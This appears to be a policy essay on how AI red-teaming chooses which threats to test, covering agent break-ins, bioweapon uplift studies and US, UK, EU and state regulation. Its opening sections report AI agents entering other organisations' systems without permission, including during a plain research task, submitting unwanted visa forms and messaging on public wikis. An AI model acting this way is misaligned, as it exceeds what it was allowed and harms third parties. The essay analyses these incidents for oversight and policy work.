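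The harm from these tests seems easier to reduce than to justify. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test machines had really been offline. Other simple precautions include listing the permitted targets, checking that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, and giving the model a working way to stop. Abandoning the tests would also have avoided these break-ins, but then the companies might have first learned about the behavior when a customer's agent did the same thing.

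### Agents that were only looking something up

Anthropic considers its own incidents unlikely to recur in ordinary use because the models involved had been told to hack. OpenAI's experience in Australia casts some doubt on the idea that models attack strangers only when given such instructions.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine accessed files without permission on a government website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said that its models had been trying to look up answers and that it had no evidence they had accessed patient records. The Australian government first heard about the incident on September 10.

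OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was not very sophisticated. He agreed that it might never have come to light if the company had not reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

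Some of the things agents have done are closer to nuisances. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them. A red team that considered only severe damage would not test for this behavior. But a model that fills in a stranger's form and one that enters a stranger's database may both be treating any system they can reach as part of their task, and testers can discover that much more safely with the form.

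### Biological weapons

No one is known to have used AI to carry out a biological attack. The argument over testing for this threat therefore depends on attempts that companies say they have blocked and on uplift studies, which compare people doing a task with an AI model to people doing it without one.

The blocked attempts show interest, but not that the people involved could have finished a weapon, with or without AI.

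Uplift studies address that question more directly, but their designs limit what they can show. The OpenAI study that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed, for example, left out laboratory work. Anthropic restricts its products partly because of its own later trials, so outsiders have good reason to want the trials' methods and numbers as well as their conclusion.

The size of a study matters as much as the task. Suppose 10% of untrained people could complete a difficult laboratory procedure unaided, and a model doubles this to 20%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model raised success from 2% to 4%, they would need more than 1,100 in each group. Laboratory space for that many people would be very expensive. A smaller study could easily find no significant effect even though the model had doubled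 the number of people able to do the work.

Tests can also err in the other direction. Researchers can't ethically ask anyone to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use harmless stand-in tasks or written questions. A model may greatly improve someone's written answers without helping them much when a cell culture dies for no obvious reason. A study of beginners also doesn't show how much a trained biologist, who may be the more realistic attacker, would gain.

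Testers have looked harder for this harm than for sycophancy, and so far it hasn't happened. Safeguards may have stopped the people who tried, the models may not have been useful enough, or few people may have tried. Each explanation would justify a different amount of future testing, but the absence of an attack is consistent with all three.

### What incident records leave out

The public learns of a harm only if someone notices it and discloses it. Google knew by July that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. It decided that the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because the model had stopped by itself and done no harm. It confirmed them in September, when The Wall Street Journal asked. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on public wikis and had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI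 has since said that it is "past time" to set standards for when it shares such incidents, in a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of agents' misbehavior, according to The Decoder.

The cluster of break-ins reported in the summer of 2026 therefore partly reflects when developers searched for them. Anthropic went through its transcripts because OpenAI had published, and it found an incident from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Developers that haven't searched will look safer than those that have. Some harms to users are also easier to notice than others. Parents who find months of messages on a child's phone can go to a lawyer or a journalist, while someone who made a bad decision because a chatbot agreed with everything they said may never think of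 the chatbot as the cause.

Press coverage distorts the record further. Journalists prefer stories with a screenshot, a victim or a famous company, so databases built from news reports will over-represent such incidents. They are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, but they don't reliably show how often it happens compared with other kinds.

Successful prevention also leaves little evidence. If a refusal deters someone who wanted to build a weapon, there is no incident to report, and the person may not have been serious. Companies' threat reports include some of these cases, but only where staff noticed an account and investigated it. A low count for some kind of harm could therefore mean that testing and safeguards worked or that the danger was always small. A manager who cut the testing because of the low count would be assuming the second explanation, which is risky.

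The record is least informative about rare catastrophes. ChatGPT has been available for four years without an AI-assisted biological attack. Applying the calculation for clean red-team results to those years gives an upper bound of about 53% on the annual chance of an attack, which rules out almost nothing. If the true chance were 1% a year, there would be a 96% chance of four years without an attack. Both calculations assume that the risk was the same each year, although the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022.

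## Who decides which threats matter

A government cannot determine from incident records how to weigh a rare catastrophe against thousands of smaller injuries. The choice depends partly on whom officials want to protect first, and from what. The British and American governments have both changed their priorities since 2023.

### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system. Its examples of flaws included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as risks from misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* contrasts this with traditional definitions, in which testers imitate an attacker. Biden's definition didn't require that,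 so getting the office chatbot to produce a slur and finding the email leak both counted as red teaming.

The order's reporting duty was much narrower than its definition of red teaming. Developers of the most powerful models had to send the government their red-team results. Until the standards agency NIST wrote guidance, those results had to include any tests the company had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves. Discrimination was not on the list. The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But the order gave biology priority before developers had reported any results under it, by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

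NIST asked the public how to write the guidance. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) recommended using threat modeling to set red-teaming priorities. They work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonprofit research group. They argued that a written threat model states the assumptions behind a claim about risk, so that others can challenge those assumptions.

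For the worst kinds of misuse, they wanted testers to play determined attackers over weeks or months. Their example was an uplift study by RAND, in which 14 teams of three planned a biological attack, some with a language model and others with only the internet. Experts in security and biology then judged the plans.

But Ee and colleagues, who recommended threat modeling as a way to set priorities, defined an AI threat model as a causal story that ends in catastrophic harm. This definition would exclude a biased hiring tool before a team could rank it against a bioweapon. The scope was narrow because their advice was mainly about what the order called dual-use foundation models, which it defined by their potential for serious risks to security, the economy or public health. They also doubted that simulating attackers would be worthwhile for smaller or unintended harms.

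In October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) listed red-team findings among the information that companies had given the Department of Commerce under the reporting duty. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The Federal Register (2025) published his replacement order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", that month.

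### Britain stops testing for bias

Rishi Sunak's government opened the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

Three months later, the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described one of its first experiments. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend a career for each. They changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupation and compared the answers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time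 and historian 74%.

A teenager who got this advice couldn't spot the bias, because each user sees only one set of answers. Nobody would post a screenshot of a chatbot suggesting a career in history, so the developer has little reason to look for the bias. A public tester is most useful for finding this kind of harm.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The serious risks included chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, for which the institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Fraud and abuse images already hurt many people, one victim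 at a time. The government was therefore separating crime and national security from other harms, rather than grave threats from milder ones.

Kyle justified the change by saying that keeping citizens safe is the main job of any government, and the announcement added that public confidence would encourage businesses to adopt AI. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. He added that his department was handling bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had.

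That last claim is only partly right. The institute had worked on weapons and hacking from the start, but its first agenda also included societal impacts as one of four areas, and it chose bias as one of the three case studies it published.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. He said that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against the technology. Kyle pointed to work elsewhere in his department, but a program that funds remedies for bias does not check each new model for it. MLex's *UK shifts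 AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that the government announced in July 2026 that it would scrap the department and distribute its functions.

In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Heidy Khlaaf (2025) of the AI Now Institute, which often criticizes the AI industry, welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate the dangers of using AI in defense. But Khlaaf warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. By this argument, even the harms that stayed on the list might not be tested properly.

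The government's best defense is that different institutions can do different tests. Ee and colleagues note that testing for chemical, biological or nuclear threats can require classified knowledge, which is concentrated in government agencies. A university could repeat the career-advice experiment with an ordinary account. It makes sense for a small public institute to do the work nobody else can, provided someone else does the rest. Birtwistle complained that the government had not said who would do that remaining work.

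### "Demonstrable" risks in the United States

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that they would no longer limit innovators. The center would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in other countries' AI systems, be the industry's main contact in government, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

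People disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from public accountability and long-term risk toward speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both readings fit Lutnick's announcement, because the center kept its security tests but also became an advocate for the companies whose models it tests.

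The case for testing for biological weapons rests on how severe an attack would be, not on whether the risk is "demonstrable". There is no known AI-assisted biological attack, whereas the British researchers demonstrated class bias using a set of fictional teenagers. An official who chooses risks on the basis of severity has to defend a judgment about how much weight to give an unlikely disaster.

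Trump's officials also disagreed with Biden's about whether bias testing prevents harm. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It said states were making companies "embed ideological bias within models", and cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that it said might force models to give false results. Biden's order had treated discriminatory output as a flaw for red teams to find, but under Trump's, trying to prevent such output could itself be a flaw. Tests can't settle that disagreement, just as they can't settle the one over Gemini's pictures of soldiers.

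In 2026 the US government took on more testing while telling the public less about it. In June, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Officials finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it, so outsiders could not check which threats it covered (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

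The center, since renamed again, to CAISSI, had also stopped publishing its research. An Associated Press story, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* (Independent en Español), reported that the center had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared politicians would change or suppress the center's findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

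### What the law makes developers examine

The European Union imposes the most direct legal duty to red-team. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The law presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order.

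In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The experts drafting the code also listed large-scale discrimination in their first version, in November 2024, but later removed it. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company makes the first judgment about whether discrimination by its model is serious and widespread enough to count. The AI Act covers bias in areas such as hiring and credit through separate rules for high-risk uses.

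Manipulation comes closest to the harms alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI. But the code covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that agrees with one lonely teenager.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it does not require particular adversarial tests. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its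 developer's or user's control.

SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident, so an attack that killed 51 people would meet it, but a chatbot that contributed to 51 separate suicides would not. The break-in at Hugging Face would also fall short, because it hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. California addresses some smaller harms in another law, SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. But a company that tested only for the harms SB 53 covers would miss most of the injuries that people have blamed on chatbots.

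SB 53 also has a marginal-risk rule, under which a danger doesn't count if the model only provides information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. Requests for bomb-making instructions, which many jailbreak papers use, would therefore seldom matter under this law.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended this year, largely follows California's definitions, and Illinois's SB 315 is similar. The laws differ mainly in reporting and auditing. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

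| Law | Harms that developers must assess | Who writes the threat models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Four named risks, plus any other systemic risks the developer identifies | The code names the four risks, and the developer works out how each could happen | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophes with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The developer, in a published framework | In force since January |
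| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | The developer, in a published framework | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | The developer, with outside audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

In all four cases, lawmakers or their appointed experts chose the disasters, and companies work out the routes that might lead to them. This division makes some sense, because a developer knows its model better than a legislature does. But a state can more easily punish a company for ignoring its own framework than for leaving the most likely route out of it. The Illinois audits could help if auditors can question the threat models themselves, but if they only check that a company did what it promised, a bad framework could pass every year.

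A first violation of New York's law can cost a company $1 million. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European Commission can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's access to the market.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month over their agents' break-ins. But the AI Act may not apply to those incidents. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think its research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU can require a company to test a model for cyberattacks but can't penalize it under the Act for an attack that happens during the test.

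State laws in California, New York and Illinois have a different weakness, in that a looser federal standard could replace them. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, also told federal officials to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

### Companies as the danger and the answer

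Spelda and Stritecky, political scientists at Charles University in Prague, argue in *Security practices in AI development* (2025) that AI companies have used the language of security to make their products acceptable. They borrow the idea of "securitization" from research on migration and terrorism, where scholars study how organizations that manage a danger also gain the authority to define it.

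They first argue that testing can't guarantee that a language model is safe. Even a simple computer program can have too many paths to check. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no choices has 2⁶⁰ paths, and a machine that tested a billion every second would need about 36 years. A language model accepts far more varied inputs. Training can't guarantee safety either, because the people who rate a model's answers make mistakes and the model may learn the wrong lesson from their ratings.

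Companies nevertheless have to persuade the public and regulators that their models are safe. According to Spelda and Stritecky, a company admits that current methods have shortcomings, announces research to address them, and cites its red teaming as evidence that the work is under way. The company thus both identifies the danger and presents itself as the one to fix it. Governments then write the same methods into policy. In their view, Biden's order treated training and red teaming as sufficient for AI safety, although neither could provide the guarantee that officials wanted.

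They make a weaker case that companies' announcements shaped the order. They don't trace who drafted it or what companies asked for, and they acknowledge that it might have included red teaming because of a successful partnership between government and industry. The order also required companies to report how they protected their models from theft, so it did not rely on red teaming alone. And companies can't be the only ones defining the danger, since Kyle and Lutnick both removed harms from the list for their own reasons.

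The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, fits the argument better. The companies promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, to stop them from hacking other systems, and to check this work through internal teams and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The companies whose agents had broken into other people's systems that summer would be responsible for preventing more break-ins.

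Public testers could provide a check, but they also depend on the companies. Khlaaf wanted evaluations to be independent of industry partnerships, but the British government announced the institute's new name alongside an agreement to work with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute tests new models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it said that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

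Britain has pledged an extra £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the funding does not give the institute a right to see a model. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the government's October plans placed "no obligation on AI developers".

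Spelda and Stritecky would give more people a say in what red teams test. They also suggest using small, single-purpose models where possible, such as one that LinkedIn developed to match candidates with jobs. Testers can examine a narrow task more thoroughly, and the people it affects can help decide what counts as a failure. The government department that already oversees the field could supervise the model. A labor regulator would readily accept that unfair rejections belong in a hiring tool's threat model, so a public body would again test for bias. The proposal does much less about general-purpose agents, which can cross from one department's field into another's during a single task.
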